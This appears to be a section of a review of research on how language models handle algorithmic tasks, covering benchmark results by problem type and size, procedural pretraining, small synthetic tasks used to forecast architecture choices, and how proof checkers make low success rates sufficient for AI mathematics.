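The average for dynamic programming is low, but scores vary widely by type of problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% on problems with a table that follows a sequence, the type closest to LIS and edit distance. It scored 30% when the table covers intervals and 18% when it covers a tree. On trees, the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 30%, more than any of the nine leading models. The output limit might explain that ranking, if stronger models write longer solutions and get cut off. Poor understanding of the algorithm can't easily explain it.

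Sun and colleagues blame the way developers train reasoning models, by rewarding solutions to mixed problems instead of teaching one algorithm at a time. They did not test this explanation by training a model on one algorithm at a time. They also found that models often set up a correct table, wrote something like "wait", and switched to another approach before filling it in.

The scores measure whether a model found the right answer, not whether it used the named algorithm. In one sample problem, eight students of different heights stand in rows of six, one and one, with the row of six in front. Heights must fall from left to right in each row and from back to front in each column. If the rows line up on the left, these rules fix everyone's place and the answer is 1. A model can work this out without the dynamic programming that the prompt asks for. A problem also counts as solved if any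 of k sampled answers is right, so for k above 1 the scores are weak evidence of reliability.

### Fresh instances of growing size

*AlgBench* reports results by algorithm, not by problem size. *BeyondBench* tests 101 models on 44 tasks and varies the problem size. Its generator takes a size and a random seed and produces an instance, such as a list of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a solver finds all valid solutions, and the marking program accepts any of them. The researchers leave out instances whose shortest solution would not fit in a model's output.

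By one estimate, each task has more than 10^15 possible instances, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given one before. Some of these instances differ only superficially. For example, renaming the pegs in Tower of Hanoi creates a new instance with essentially the same solution.

Accuracy fell at very different rates as the problems grew:

- **Sudoku:** models that solved 80% to 90% of 4 × 4 grids solved fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 grids.
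- **Tower of Hanoi:** most open models did well with three to five disks and failed with six or more.
- **Graph colouring:** GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 100% at 12 points to 77% at 40.
- **Letter arithmetic**, where each letter stands for a digit: GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words may add constraints that narrow the search.

The study labels its ten hard tasks as NP-complete problems, which have no known fast method for all large cases. That label doesn't explain these differences, because Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, and another hard task, finding the order of multiplying matrices that takes the fewest operations, has a fast, standard dynamic programming solution.

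Unlike *AlgBench*, the study also tested some models with tools. On the hard tasks, they scored as follows:

| Model | No tools | Code | Code, calculator and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% |

The main ranking uses GPT-5's results with tools. From these, the researchers report that GPT-5 beats the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 12 points on the hard tasks, and suggest that size alone can't explain the lead. But without tools, GPT-5 is 9 points behind GPT-OSS-120B's 59.4%. In the last column, GPT-5-nano gains 21 points from a calculator and web search after it already had code, which is puzzling because code can do anything a calculator can and web search added almost nothing on average.

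### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

In *BeyondBench*, mathematics training did not consistently improve results on algorithmic tasks, although it should if both draw on one general ability. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 48.5% overall, compared with 53.4% for the ordinary version. It scored 9 points higher on number sequences but 21 points lower on the hard tasks. Formatting may account for much of that loss, because the mathematics version followed the required answer format only 78% of the time on the hard tasks, against nearly 100% for the ordinary version. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mathematics version did better overall, with 27.6% against 19.6%.

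Transfer from procedures to language has stronger support. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on short sequences generated by simple programs, then trained them in the ordinary way. The procedural tasks included removing duplicates from a list, sorting a list, continuing a string of nested brackets, and updating a *cellular automaton*, a row of bits in which each new bit depends on a few neighbouring ones.

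In the smallest experiments, two-layer models then learned other algorithmic tasks. Nested brackets raised accuracy at recalling one of 30 stored pairs from about 10% to 98%. Randomly reordering the tokens in the practice sequences removed the benefit, so the structure of the sequences mattered. The following results are averages over ten runs:

| First training | Recall | Addition | Addition, units first | Sorting |
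|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Removing duplicates, keeping only the attention weights | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention weights from removing duplicates, feed-forward weights from the automaton | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

Training on one procedure could hurt performance on another. Training a model to remove duplicates lowered its score on addition with the units first by 32 points, while training it on the cellular automaton raised the score by 15. A plausible reason for the difference is that the automaton and this kind of addition both work through local updates. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they ruled out two simple explanations, a change in the overall size of the weights and a general sharpening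 of attention.

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models on web text, code and simple mathematics. Training first on about two million generated tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, lowered the prediction error on all three. With a similarly small number of generated tokens (ten million for mathematics), models needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to match the error of models trained without them. They reset the token vectors before ordinary training, so the benefit did not come from anything the model had learned about particular tokens.

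More generated data did not always help, and the gain may shrink in large models. The largest experiments trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 10.5 billion tokens, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is little data for models of that size by current standards. Lower prediction error also does not necessarily mean better reasoning. A 124-million-parameter model with the extra training began to solve some short programming problems in one test, while the same model without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

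The experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues address a different kind of transfer, from a theory about one-layer models to the training of real language models. Alongside the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct described earlier, they trained a model that had learned only from worked solutions to easier problems of the same type. Again they rewarded only correct answers in the required format:

| Difficulty of problems in reward training | Accuracy at difficulty 20 |
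|---|---|
| 20 only | 43.2% |
| 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Easy problems thus helped both a model with general language training and one without it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Training only on very easy problems also failed, so the mix of difficulties matters.

Both experiments used generated systems of equations, so the Qwen experiment, which Ran-Milo and colleagues call "real-world", is real-world only in its choice of model. Neither experiment shows that practice on such equations makes a model better at competition mathematics or code. They support the more limited conclusion that a small synthetic task can be used to find which mixture of training problems will work in a larger model.

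### Predicting which architecture does better

Synthetic tasks could also help developers predict, with little compute, which of two architectures will work better at full size, since they can't train both at that scale. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared architectures on generated tasks that isolate individual abilities, using models with under 100 million parameters. The results favoured *Canon layers*, a small addition that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

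In ordinary training of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, the advantage was mostly too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. A sequel in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026), tested the predictions with 64 larger training runs, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens of text. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them on the average of 13 standard benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, models with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

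The small tasks had also suggested that Canon layers would let a simple linear-attention model catch up with Gated DeltaNet, whose update rule is more elaborate. The table shows results for improved versions of both at 8 billion parameters:

| Model | 13 standard benchmarks | Questions about a supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Transformer with Canon layers | 67.7 | 64.8 |
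| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 61.0 |
| Gated linear attention with Canon layers | 68.0 | 61.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 61.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers | 68.2 | 62.1 |

On the standard benchmarks, the gap between the two linear models shrank from 0.4 to 0.2 points. Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU.

The linear models match or beat the transformer on standard benchmarks but do worse when the answer is in the text they were just given. When a person's birth year appeared 500 tokens earlier, transformers recalled it at least 99.5% of the time, and linear models between 72% and 98%. At 2,000 tokens, no linear model got above 73%. Much larger linear models therefore still have the recall weakness of small ones, even though each block's memory in the larger models holds about a million numbers, far more than storing 500 tokens requires.

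These are among the best tests of whether small synthetic tasks have predictive value, but Allen-Zhu was testing his own forecasts on architectures he had helped to design. He also varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. The small tasks had separated architectures by how well they combine several facts, but that forecast remains unconfirmed because hardly any model in the large runs could combine even two. Given three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, most models did no better than guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, compared with 33% by chance, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

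Forecasts about architectures are also easier to make than forecasts about individual tasks. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small trained models and large pretrained ones often succeeded on different tasks, so a small model's success at the majority task did not predict a large model's success at it.

### Why limits on one pass do not limit AI mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

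This is consistent with a proof that transformers of fixed depth can't evaluate long arithmetic expressions, because that theorem concerns direct prediction. A system that writes out its work gets a new pass through the layers for every token, and if it can run programs, it can hand a long calculation to software that has no such depth limit. The theorems still limit how much the system can do between one written token and the next, but not which problems it can eventually solve.

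A proof checker also makes a low success rate sufficient. Suppose a model finds a correct argument for some step in 1% of independent attempts. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct argument is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and the checker will identify it. The roughly 495 failed attempts use time and money, but the checker keeps them out of the proof.

By contrast, everyday use often requires every answer to be right, with no checker to discard the wrong ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Even without the variants, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row only 86% of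 the time.

The exam is not mainly a test of algorithms, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues also based the questions on ones that some model had already got wrong, so the 86% figure does not estimate reliability on easy questions in general. It does show that a model can fail on easy questions it can usually answer, and proving a famous theorem does not guarantee that a model will avoid such failures. Repeated attempts can make models reliable on easy tasks too, but only with a way to select the right answer, such as the voting that let a small model solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.
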